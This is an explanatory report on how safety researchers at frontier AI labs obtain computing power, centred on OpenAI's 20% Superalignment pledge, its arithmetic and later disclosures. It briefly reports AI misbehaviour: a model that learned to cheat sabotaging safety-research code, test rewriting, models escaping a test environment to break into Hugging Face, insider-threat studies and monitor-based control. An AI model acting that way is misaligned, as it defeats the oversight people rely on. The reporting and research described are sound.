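# Safety researchers inside frontier AI companies: how they win computing power, how they criticise their employers, and the risk of safety-washing

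## Who are the safety researchers inside AI companies, and why do they need computing power?

Companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems employ people to find, prevent or limit harmful behaviour by those systems. Most of these safety researchers work on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These models learn from very large amounts of text, and the newest can write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Experiments on them require many specialised chips, which the researchers usually get from the company whose models they examine.

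A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta as the best-resourced. Their main advantage over universities is computing power, or compute, which people in the field measure in chips, chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

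AI labs use part of their compute to run finished models for customers and part, called R&D compute, to do research and train new models. Epoch AI makes the same distinction when it breaks down what AI companies spend. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) further divides R&D compute into capability research and safety research, which compete with customers for the same chips. Gan notes that Anthropic has described its compute in a company filing as "a single, fungible pool" and has said that demand has historically exceeded supply. So when a safety experiment uses a chip-hour, another team's training run or some customers have to wait.

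Capability research is meant to make models more capable. A team might try new training methods until a model fixes more software bugs than the last one did. Safety research is meant to find, prevent or limit harmful behaviour. A team might try to talk a new model into explaining how to make a bomb, and record how often it complies. Alignment research is the part of safety research meant to make a model's aims and conduct match what people intend. For example, researchers might train a coding model to report that its program failed a test instead of quietly rewriting the test so the program passes.

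Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) say in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that the border between safety and capability research is not sharp. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful and therefore easier to sell. In a 2023 essay on its approach to safety, Anthropic acknowledged the long argument over whether this "really" was safety research, and answered that it was, since later safety methods grew out of it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a definition strict enough for a legal limit on capability research. They concluded that the boundaries were too unclear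 for a perfect definition and chose to count doubtful cases as capability work. A company describing its own research has an incentive to count those cases as safety work.

### What the teams do

Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% dealt with better ways to use human feedback in training, 24% with interpretability (trying to work out what happens inside a model), 13% with robustness (behaving well on strange or hostile inputs), and 11% with tests for dangerous capabilities. They found none on how to limit the damage from a model that its own developer does not trust.

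Publications are an imperfect guide because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, a lab may withhold results that would help rivals or attackers. The count is also more than two years old. Labs now use AI agents (models that act on computers over many steps) for much of their internal work, and someone has to monitor them. One of the three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) is how well the company can oversee its agents and intervene when they act on its own systems.

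Some safety researchers study models by examining their internal workings, or by provoking bad behaviour under controlled conditions to learn where it comes from. Others test new models before release, as OpenAI's Preparedness team has done since 2023. According to Obsolete, an online publication about AI, the team's first rulebook covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other researchers work on training. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model grades answers against a written list of principles, and the company trains on those grades so that it needs fewer human judges. Some researchers build monitors, often a second model that reads what the first one is doing and flags or blocks suspicious steps.

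AI companies often reorganise their safety teams, OpenAI most of all. Its Superalignment team, set up to learn how to control AI more capable than people, lasted from July 2023 to May 2024. A smaller group, Mission Alignment, followed in September 2024. It had six members when OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), a Chinese-language review of the big labs' safety teams. By then Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, was leading the Alignment Science team at Anthropic.

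*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI moved its safety teams in July 2026 under Mia Glaese, in the newly created post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems who left at the time, had worked on model alignment, rule-based rewards for training and the Preparedness tests. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the new structure would bring safety into decisions about models and releases earlier and more directly. That could be a real improvement, because a team that first sees a model shortly before launch can do little except object. But one executive is now responsible for both the progress of research and the people who may want to delay it.

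### How many there are

Nobody outside the companies knows how many safety researchers they employ, and the published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a survey posted on the forum LessWrong, lists 40 full-time technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Those 90 people are about 15% of the roughly 600 the survey counts worldwide. The figures are based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and on what the author called an intuitive guess. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's team had passed 40. Another noticed that each edition of the survey revised the figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the current ones were probably too low by 50 to 100%.

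In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of the number of safety researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI as of March 2026. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short digest of the column, puts her estimate at about 373 out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves around 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

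OpenAI is unlikely to have grown from 15 safety researchers to 200 between the two estimates, which almost certainly count different jobs. The 2025 survey counted only teams that work full time on advancing technical safety or interpretability, so it left out engineers who spend a third of their week on it. Olson's tally doesn't include a definition of "safety", which at a technology company can also cover policy staff and the people who deal with abusive accounts. The narrower count is probably more relevant to compute, though it is likely too low. Both numbers are small compared with the staff who build and sell the models, and both are old for an industry that grows this quickly.

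### Why the work needs chips and unreleased models

Experiments on a model consist mostly of training it or running it repeatedly. Suppose a team suspects that rewarding a model for passing software tests also teaches it to cheat more generally. The team trains one copy with the reward, one without it and one with the reward and a proposed fix. It then gives each copy thousands of tasks, has another model grade the results, and repeats the experiment in case the first outcome was a fluke. Every step takes chips, and larger models take more of them. Anthropic ran a similar study in 2025 and found that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks sabotaged code for safety research 12% of the time, although nobody had trained it to deceive.

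The team can sometimes use a small, cheap model instead. The main argument against relying on one, made in Anthropic's 2023 essay, is that large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes through sudden changes that nobody predicted, and that some of the most worrying problems may appear only once a model understands its own situation or can deceive people successfully. A researcher with last year's model may therefore miss those problems. Testing before release requires access to the unreleased model, and interpretability requires the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret, so outsiders can mostly just send text in and read the text that comes out.

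Anthropic also used this argument to justify its own existence, reasoning that safety research needs frontier models, so an organisation that cares about safety should build them. It acknowledged a difficult trade-off, since the same work could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. Safety researchers' need for access to the best models doesn't by itself mean that more companies should be making them.

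Anthropic's May 2024 paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* is the clearest example of safety research that needs a lot of computing power. The researchers wanted to find the "features" of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's current models. Features are patterns of internal activity that stand for recognisable things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in code. A single artificial neuron usually takes part in many such patterns, so studying neurons one at a time reveals little. The team therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on recordings of activity from the middle of the model. This network rebuilds each recording by adding together a few entries from a large dictionary, and training adjusts the dictionary to bring the rebuilt versions close to the originals. If this works, each entry corresponds to one feature.

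The largest dictionary had 34 million entries, but the team thought it was probably still short by orders of magnitude. Claude could name every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Finding features for rarer ideas requires a bigger dictionary and more text to train it on, and the process has to be repeated for each additional layer of the model. The team wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had.

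Since 2024, researchers have moved away from trying to complete the list. In 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing how features influence one another as the model produces a particular answer, which lets a researcher follow one piece of behaviour without cataloguing everything else in the model. A more recent Anthropic technique, natural language autoencoders, translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. The 2024 estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power interpretability needs today. It does show that an apparently modest request, to see everything a model represents, can require more computing power than building the model.

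Some interpretability research needs less computing power. Delaney and colleagues note that improving the techniques does not require the largest models, which is one reason they think universities are well placed to do it. Researchers need access to frontier models when they want to know whether a technique works on the model that millions of people are about to use.

Some safety research needs little computing power. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed that two AI systems should argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They hoped this would let a person judge questions too hard to settle alone. Much of their paper analysed mathematically which questions a limited judge could decide correctly if both sides argued as well as possible. Its only machine-learning experiment used small pictures of handwritten digits. A simple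 program that saw just six pixels of each picture named the right digit 59% of the time, and 89% of the time when two competing systems chose the pixels. A university could have paid for all of this work, but testing whether debate keeps a frontier model honest requires a frontier model.

Theoretical safety research needs so little computing power that measures based on compute almost entirely miss it. Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs little computation as negligible for their purposes, which is reasonable if the aim is to limit capability research. But ignoring such work would mislead anyone who judged a lab's safety effort by its share of compute alone. For example, Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

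### What the employer supplies

A safety researcher at a frontier lab depends on the company for chips, models, a salary and often shares. The company also decides when to release a model and how much to test it first, and the researcher may come to think its conduct is dangerous. In most of science, the funder of a study is separate from its subject, but a lab researcher who reports that a model is unsafe is reporting on a product whose revenue funds their future experiments.

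Employees usually earn their shares in instalments over several years, a process known as vesting, so anyone who leaves early gives up the part not yet earned. While a company is private, its staff also have few chances to sell. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, from June 2026, noted that a stock-market listing could let some Anthropic employees turn their shares into money. Until they sell, their wealth depends on the company's value, which a damaging public statement about safety could lower. This gives researchers a reason to keep quiet, though it does not prove that any particular researcher has done so. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a researcher who says nothing agrees with the company.

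Contracts can also make it harder for researchers to leave. Fortune (2025) described reports that Google DeepMind was enforcing clauses that barred some AI researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, a long absence in a field where a model can be out of date within a year.

AI companies also depend on their researchers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers good enough to push the frontier are so scarce that pay packages for the most sought-after reached hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep such people. This bargaining power belongs primarily to researchers who make models more capable. Safety researchers share in it when they have the same skills, as they often do, or when their colleagues who work on capabilities agree with them.

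They can also leave. Leike criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety and went to Anthropic, where he could still study a frontier lab's models but was again employed by the lab that made them. Researchers who move to a university or a non-profit can usually speak more freely, if their contracts allow it, but they have far fewer chips and mostly work with models that the companies have already released.

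## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power?

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control a superintelligence, an AI system much smarter than any human. The company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the following four years. Some people who worried about AI risk welcomed this as the most substantial commitment any major lab had made.

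Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Most of the previous alignment team joined them. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported.

The team believed that training on human feedback would stop working once people could no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and run it on a very large number of chips. To get there, the team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, search automatically for bad behaviour and its causes inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI gave itself four years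 to solve the core technical problems.

### The experiment with a weak supervisor

The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came out in December 2023. Nobody could yet test how people would supervise a superintelligence, so the researchers used a small model in place of the person and a large one in place of the superintelligence. They trained the small model on a task and had it label new examples, and it labelled some incorrectly. They then trained the large model on those labels and compared it with an identical model trained on correct ones.

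They measured how much of the gap between the two models the large one recovered when trained on the small one's flawed labels. Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right and the large one gets 90% after training on correct labels. If the large model gets 75% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap. If it copied all the small model's mistakes, it would get 60% and recover none of the gap.

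The large models usually did better than their supervisors. In the most striking case, a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019, trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The researchers changed the training to reward GPT-4 for keeping its own confident answers when the supervisor disagreed, and on language tasks it did almost as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The method worked much less well when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to how companies align their models. The researchers also warned that future models might imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's.

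This was a useful first result, and few people outside OpenAI could have obtained it, since it required training GPT-4 itself. But it was far from an automated alignment researcher. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### How OpenAI shared out its chips

Kahn's May 2024 article in Fortune is the most detailed public account of how OpenAI distributed compute at the time. The company set a compute budget for its teams and reassessed it every quarter. A team that needed more for a new project between budget rounds could ask for "flex compute", chips beyond its allocation.

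About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that its regular budget never came close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They also said OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

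All of these sources were anonymous. They told Kahn they were afraid of losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements then allowed it to take back shares from former staff who criticised it. None of the sources said how much computing power the team received, but they agreed on the main point, and Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

OpenAI had reasons to be careful with its chips. In November 2023 it stopped accepting new subscribers to the paid version of ChatGPT for about a month because it could not keep up with demand. A team of some 25 people may also have been unable to make good use of a fifth of the company's compute in its first year, and the team's own plan called for the most compute at the end, when it would have an automated researcher to run. These are decent arguments for a small budget at the start, but they do much less to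 explain why OpenAI refused flex requests, which were for chips the team already had a use for. A company that promises a share of its compute in advance is also presumably trying to protect the work from this kind of competition with products.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's problems with compute began. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, who was on the board, voted for the firing but said he regretted his part in it when most of the staff rebelled. Altman came back within days. Sutskever never returned to work, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. Five sources said the problems became worse after the firing, because Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence in the company to argue successfully for its allocation. Another said the problems had been there from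 the start.

Both accounts could be true if the team was always short of computing power and the shortage then got worse. But they suggest different explanations. If the five are right, the promise depended on one powerful person and weakened when he fell out with the chief executive. If the other source is right, even a cofounder who led the team could not get OpenAI to keep the promise, and the crisis explains little of the shortage.

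### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024. Leike explained his reasons in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and that they had reached a breaking point. In his view, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Compute was one part of this broader complaint. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months, and that it was getting harder and harder to do its research.

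OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. Kahn noted that they emphasised testing models under development much more than theoretical approaches to future, more powerful ones. That view of how to make AI safe is defensible, but it moves away from the problem for which OpenAI had set the compute aside ten months earlier.

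In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the case for folding the safety researchers into OpenAI's wider research arm, though he granted that critics had good reason to doubt the company would give safety enough priority. Researchers who sit with the people training the next model can work on that model directly, and may not have to ask for chips of their own. But without a separate team, there was no longer a budget that anyone could compare with the pledge.

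More people left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 remained of the roughly 30 staff who had worked on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Those who left included Collin Burns, first author of the weak-supervisor paper, and the cofounder John Schulman. Kokotajlo had quit before many of them left, so his count is partly second-hand, and he said he could not speak for everyone's reasons. He also said some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

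*OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026) describes Mission Alignment, the small team that OpenAI dissolved in February 2026, as Superalignment's successor. This seems generous, since OpenAI created the team four months after Superalignment ended and there is no public sign that it ever had a compute pledge of its own. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

### What 20% would have come to

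One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% a year for four years, or 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. All of these are smaller than they sound, because the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, and it has bought an enormous number of chips since.

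A made-up example shows how much this matters. Let one fleet be all the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, and assume the company's compute triples every year. Over four years it has 1, 3, 9 and 27 fleets, or 40 fleet-years in total. The table shows alignment's share of each year's compute if OpenAI set aside a fifth of the 2023 fleet every year, and if it instead spread a fifth of one fleet-year over all four years.

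| Year of the pledge | Compute, in 2023 fleets | A fifth of the 2023 fleet every year | A fifth of one fleet-year, spread over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 3 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Third | 9 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 27 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All four | 40 | 2% (0.8 fleet-years) | 0.5% (0.2 fleet-years) |

Neither version comes close to 8 fleet-years, which is 20% of the compute the company would have over the whole period. The team's share would be small even if it did most of its work in the final year. If it used 1% of the 2023 fleet in each of the first three years, the remaining 0.17 fleet-years would be about 0.6% of the company's compute in the fourth. In that year, OpenAI could supply the smaller version's entire 0.2 fleet-years by lending alignment researchers all its chips for less than three days.

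The result depends on how fast the fleet grows, but it stays well below 20% even if the fleet only doubled every year. In that case, the two versions would come to about 5% and 1.3% of the total. Tripling is probably closer to what happened, since Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that OpenAI's spending on compute grew threefold a year. "Secured" may also have included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If those orders already covered the second year's fleet, a fifth of everything secured would come to 2 fleet-years, or 5% of the total.

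So although the pledge was large for a new research team in 2023, it was modest for a company growing this quickly. OpenAI did write "secured to date", and a careful reader could have worked out that the pledge excluded any compute it secured later. But it did little to correct people who took the promise to be 20% of all its compute, and at some point it used similar wording itself. ConductAtlas, a website that monitors changes to companies' published policies, has a copy of an OpenAI safety page where the company said it had set up the Superalignment team and was "committing 20% of our compute" to the problem.

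### Was the compute meant for the team?

In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the resources it had secured by July 2023 to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It wrote that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that the company was continuing to uphold it. Altman said the same on X.

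The original announcement gives this reading some support. OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", without promising all of it to Leike's Superalignment team. In the next sentence it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute, from developing new methods to deploying them.

However, besides naming a different recipient, OpenAI's letter changed the purpose of the compute from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general. The 2023 announcement had separated the two, describing the new team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on making ChatGPT safer and dealing with misuse, bias, disinformation and other problems. A company that sells a chatbot has to do much of that work anyway. If it counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could keep the promise without doing any extra research on superintelligence.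 The announcement also opened by presenting the new team and the compute as parts of one effort, and people close to the company appear to have understood it that way.

The most reasonable reading is probably that the compute was for research on aligning superintelligence, with the Superalignment team as the main user but not the only one. On that reading, OpenAI could have defended its small allocation to the team by showing that other groups had used the compute for the same problem. It has not published any such evidence.

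It is also too early to say that OpenAI has broken the literal promise, because the four years do not end until July 2027. The evidence supports the narrower charge that OpenAI deprived the team it had created for this purpose of computing power, then described the promise in a way that made the team's treatment irrelevant to whether it had kept the promise.

### What came out in 2026

In 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the New Yorker, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* They found that the Superalignment team had received only 1 to 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to a short summary, daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. They also discussed the investigation in a podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

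The team existed only during the first year of the pledge, when the example above would have given it 20% or 5%. A share of 1 to 2% is below both. It would be consistent with a plan to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the team about such a plan. The comparison is rough because the summary doesn't date the figure or specify whether the total included chips used to serve customers. But even if the team's true share were twice as high, it would still be below 5%.

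The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which began in Oakland in late April 2026, might have produced firmer evidence. Musk, who also cofounded OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its founding mission for commercial gain. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024 after it disbanded the AGI readiness team she worked on, testified that people there often talked about AGI and safety when she joined in 2021. "Over time it became more like a product-focused organization," she said, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. She also described how Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it.

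This fits Leike's account of the company's priorities, but Campbell was not on his team, and no witness is known to have testified about how much compute the team received. The trial was a poor place to find out, because the judge had warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Fortune reported on 18 May that the jury had ruled against Musk. He said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict does not bear on whether OpenAI kept its promise about compute.

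### What OpenAI has disclosed since

A different 20% figure appeared in August 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI models undergoing hacking tests had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI also suspected that Astra, an unreleased model, might be good enough at hacking to reach the highest risk level in its own rules. It paused some training for two weeks and expanded the monitoring of its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models.

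For every 100 chip-hours that a monitored model runs, the detectors and the AI investigators behind them use about 20 more. OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This is real spending on safety, and it may prevent another break-in. But it is mostly a running cost of using dangerous models, whereas the 2023 pledge was for research into aligning much more capable ones.

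The difference matters because OpenAI could count both under the terms of its letter to the senators. Suppose that in the fourth year of the example the company monitors a tenth of its compute. The monitoring then uses another 2% of the fleet, or 0.54 fleet-years over the year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach the 0.2 fleet-years in the smaller version of the pledge in under five months without running any alignment experiments.

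OpenAI has been less specific about alignment research itself. In August it promised to keep investing "aggressively" in such research and said that safety and alignment work would be the first to move into its new, more secure computing environments, but it gave no share, amount or date. It has also funded some alignment research outside the company, including a further $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a research fund, according to the news digest *OpenAI Watch*.

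In September the company did publish some data on how it uses its chips, in *Research acceleration* (2026). After it restricted work on Astra in August, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These numbers imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in question and that the total fell by only around 2%. OpenAI concluded that when new safety controls restrict one use of compute, researchers will find another. A slowdown in capability research therefore does not automatically free chips for alignment researchers.

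OpenAI also reported that most of the Astra-class training experiments between 20 July and 6 August, measured by chips allocated, were meant to test safety and security improvements. It can therefore sort at least some of its compute by purpose, but it has not published the share used for alignment research, either for that period or for any year since 2023.

The problem the pledge was meant to solve is still open. On the day OpenAI released those data, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He described meaningful progress and called Astra significantly better aligned than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. He also still wanted to automate alignment research, as Sutskever and Leike had planned. OpenAI now hopes to have an automated AI researcher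 by March 2028, eight months after the four years run out, and says this researcher could also work on alignment.

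## How do safety researchers win computing power inside a company?

In 2023 OpenAI publicly pledged a large amount of compute to its Superalignment team, but the team still had to request chips every quarter, and managers still turned requests down. Safety teams at other labs also compete with their colleagues for compute, usually without such a specific promise. Labs publish very little about how they divide compute between teams. Most of what outsiders know comes from talks, job advertisements and forum posts by staff, who probably write more about arrangements that worked than about requests that failed.

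### Senior sponsors and release rules

The simplest way to get compute is to have an ally among the people who hand it out. Ilya Sutskever was that ally at OpenAI until November 2023, according to five of Fortune's sources.

A sponsor can also give a team standing with colleagues who would otherwise ignore it. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger announced a new three-person team, including himself, in *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. Its "mandate from the organization", as he called it, was to look for ways the company's alignment methods and tests could fail, and demonstrate them by experiment. Such a team mostly brings bad news, so without senior backing, other teams would have little reason to lend it models or chips.

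Sponsorship fails when the sponsor leaves, loses influence or changes their mind, but a written rule can still apply. By October 2024, Hubinger's team had a role under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary commitments on handling catastrophic risks. Hubinger (2024) explained in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that a new version of the policy required an internal review.

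If rules like this prevent a company from launching a model until certain tests are complete, the people who want to launch it also want the testers to have enough chips. The rules also create jobs. In *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, Heaton, an Anthropic employee, advertised for engineers to build and run the tests that the policy requires, and for scientists specialising in biosecurity, cyberattacks and models that act on their own.

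However, a release rule secures computing power for the tests it names and little else. A lab can test whether a model helps people make weapons without funding any research into why models deceive. The lab also writes the rule and decides when it applies. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI models, examined one such decision in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. When crossing a threshold triggers extra safety work, a company that judges its models to be just below the threshold also delays that work.

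Sometimes a company doesn't wait for the tests, as Rosie Campbell testified about the release of GPT-4 in India.

### Work that also improves the product

A safety team needs less protection if its results help sell the product. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team studies how Claude affects the way people think, work and treat one another. It interviewed nearly 81,000 users about what they want from AI and what they fear. On its web page, *Societal Impacts*, the team describes turning its findings into changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and "product improvements". Any company with a chatbot would find such research useful, whatever it thought about catastrophic risk.

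This approach works even when nobody in charge cares much about safety, since a product manager can be the sponsor. It fails when the research has no commercial use, or when the findings suggest that the company should delay its product or sell a slower or more expensive one. It may also gradually change what the team studies. If researchers get chips most easily for questions that interest the product teams, they will probably ask more of those questions.

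### Public pledges

Staff can quote a company's pledge in a budget meeting. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates and a log of changes, and says a dated goal is meant to provide a "forcing function".

The log is a rare record of how well this works. One goal was a "moonshot" project to find out how Anthropic could do its main work under extreme security, including on systems cut off from outside networks. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to put the resources temporarily into another of its goals. The same day, it chose not to set a new goal for data retention, partly because it expected other internal processes to supply enough pressure.

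In October Anthropic judged that it had broadly achieved the substance of the first phase. It had built prototype environments to learn how much the security measures would reduce productivity, but had not focused on matching physical security, "in favor of other work". The project's resources were not protected by the public date, but because the date was public, the company had to explain in writing how it had used them instead. Staff who want the physical controls can now cite that explanation.

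The economic model in Gan's paper gives some reason to think a company can sensibly promise compute for safety research that nobody has designed yet. Among the rules Gan tested that give safety a constant share of compute, committing to the share before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also speeds up capability research. Vague wording is a bigger problem than committing early, because a pledge like OpenAI's 20% gives a team no exact figure to hold the company to.

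### Departures and incidents

Researchers can also threaten to leave for a rival. The threat is believable because several companies want the same people, as Jan Leike's move to Anthropic showed. It also fits the reasons people seem to have for leaving. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside*, a January 2025 essay by Buck Shlegeris of the non-profit Redwood Research, described talking to many people who had left leading AI companies over concerns that the companies were not cautious enough. The commenter said most had found the work unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere. A company that wanted to keep such people could offer them better conditions, including more compute.

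There is no well-documented case of a lab giving safety researchers more computing power because they threatened to leave, though such bargains would normally be private. The threat works only if the company would mind losing them. When Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, it disbanded their team. One commenter suggested that a company might conclude that people who worry about misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) constantly cause problems, and stop hiring them.

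An accident can get safety researchers computing power faster than any of this. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI quickly found chips for monitoring and safety experiments, though it had routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for flex compute.

Incidents help safety researchers win computing power because they provide a record of what a model did, rather than an argument about what it might do. Because that record covers only what has already happened, the company will spend first on preventing a repeat, and dangers that have not yet caused an accident gain little. Interest may also fade once the immediate problem seems fixed.

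Safety researchers can try to produce evidence of risk before an accident happens. Shlegeris lists this among the main things concerned staff could do, since concrete evidence might make a company more willing to act. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study of June 2025, which examined how language models could become insider threats, is an example. But one reader of Shlegeris's essay pointed out that a careless company has an obvious reason to stop such research or keep it from being published.

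### Small requests, and the dispute over 3%

Shlegeris wrote his essay about people with almost none of these advantages. He imagined a rushed AI company that sometimes talks about AI risk but does not take misalignment seriously, and asked what ten very concerned employees could still do there.

He assumes that the company is a "do-ocracy", where people who want to do something can mostly just do it. The ten have little political capital, so letting them carry on must be easier for the company than firing them. Their safety measures must use few resources, and he sometimes imagined the group having 3% of the company's compute. The measures must also be very easy for everyone else to comply with, because colleagues will undo anything that makes their own work harder. The methods can be complicated as long as only the team has to deal with the complications.

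On these assumptions, Shlegeris thought ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company. Several readers with experience of the labs thought he was too optimistic. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic wrote that the essay far overestimated the group's influence and resources.

Part of the dispute was about the 3%. A commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise the figure reasoned that having ten people out of perhaps 1,000 researchers suggests a share of about 1% of the compute. The commenter thought the ten might get somewhat more because some of their projects, such as monitoring how the company uses its own models, would look reasonable to anyone.

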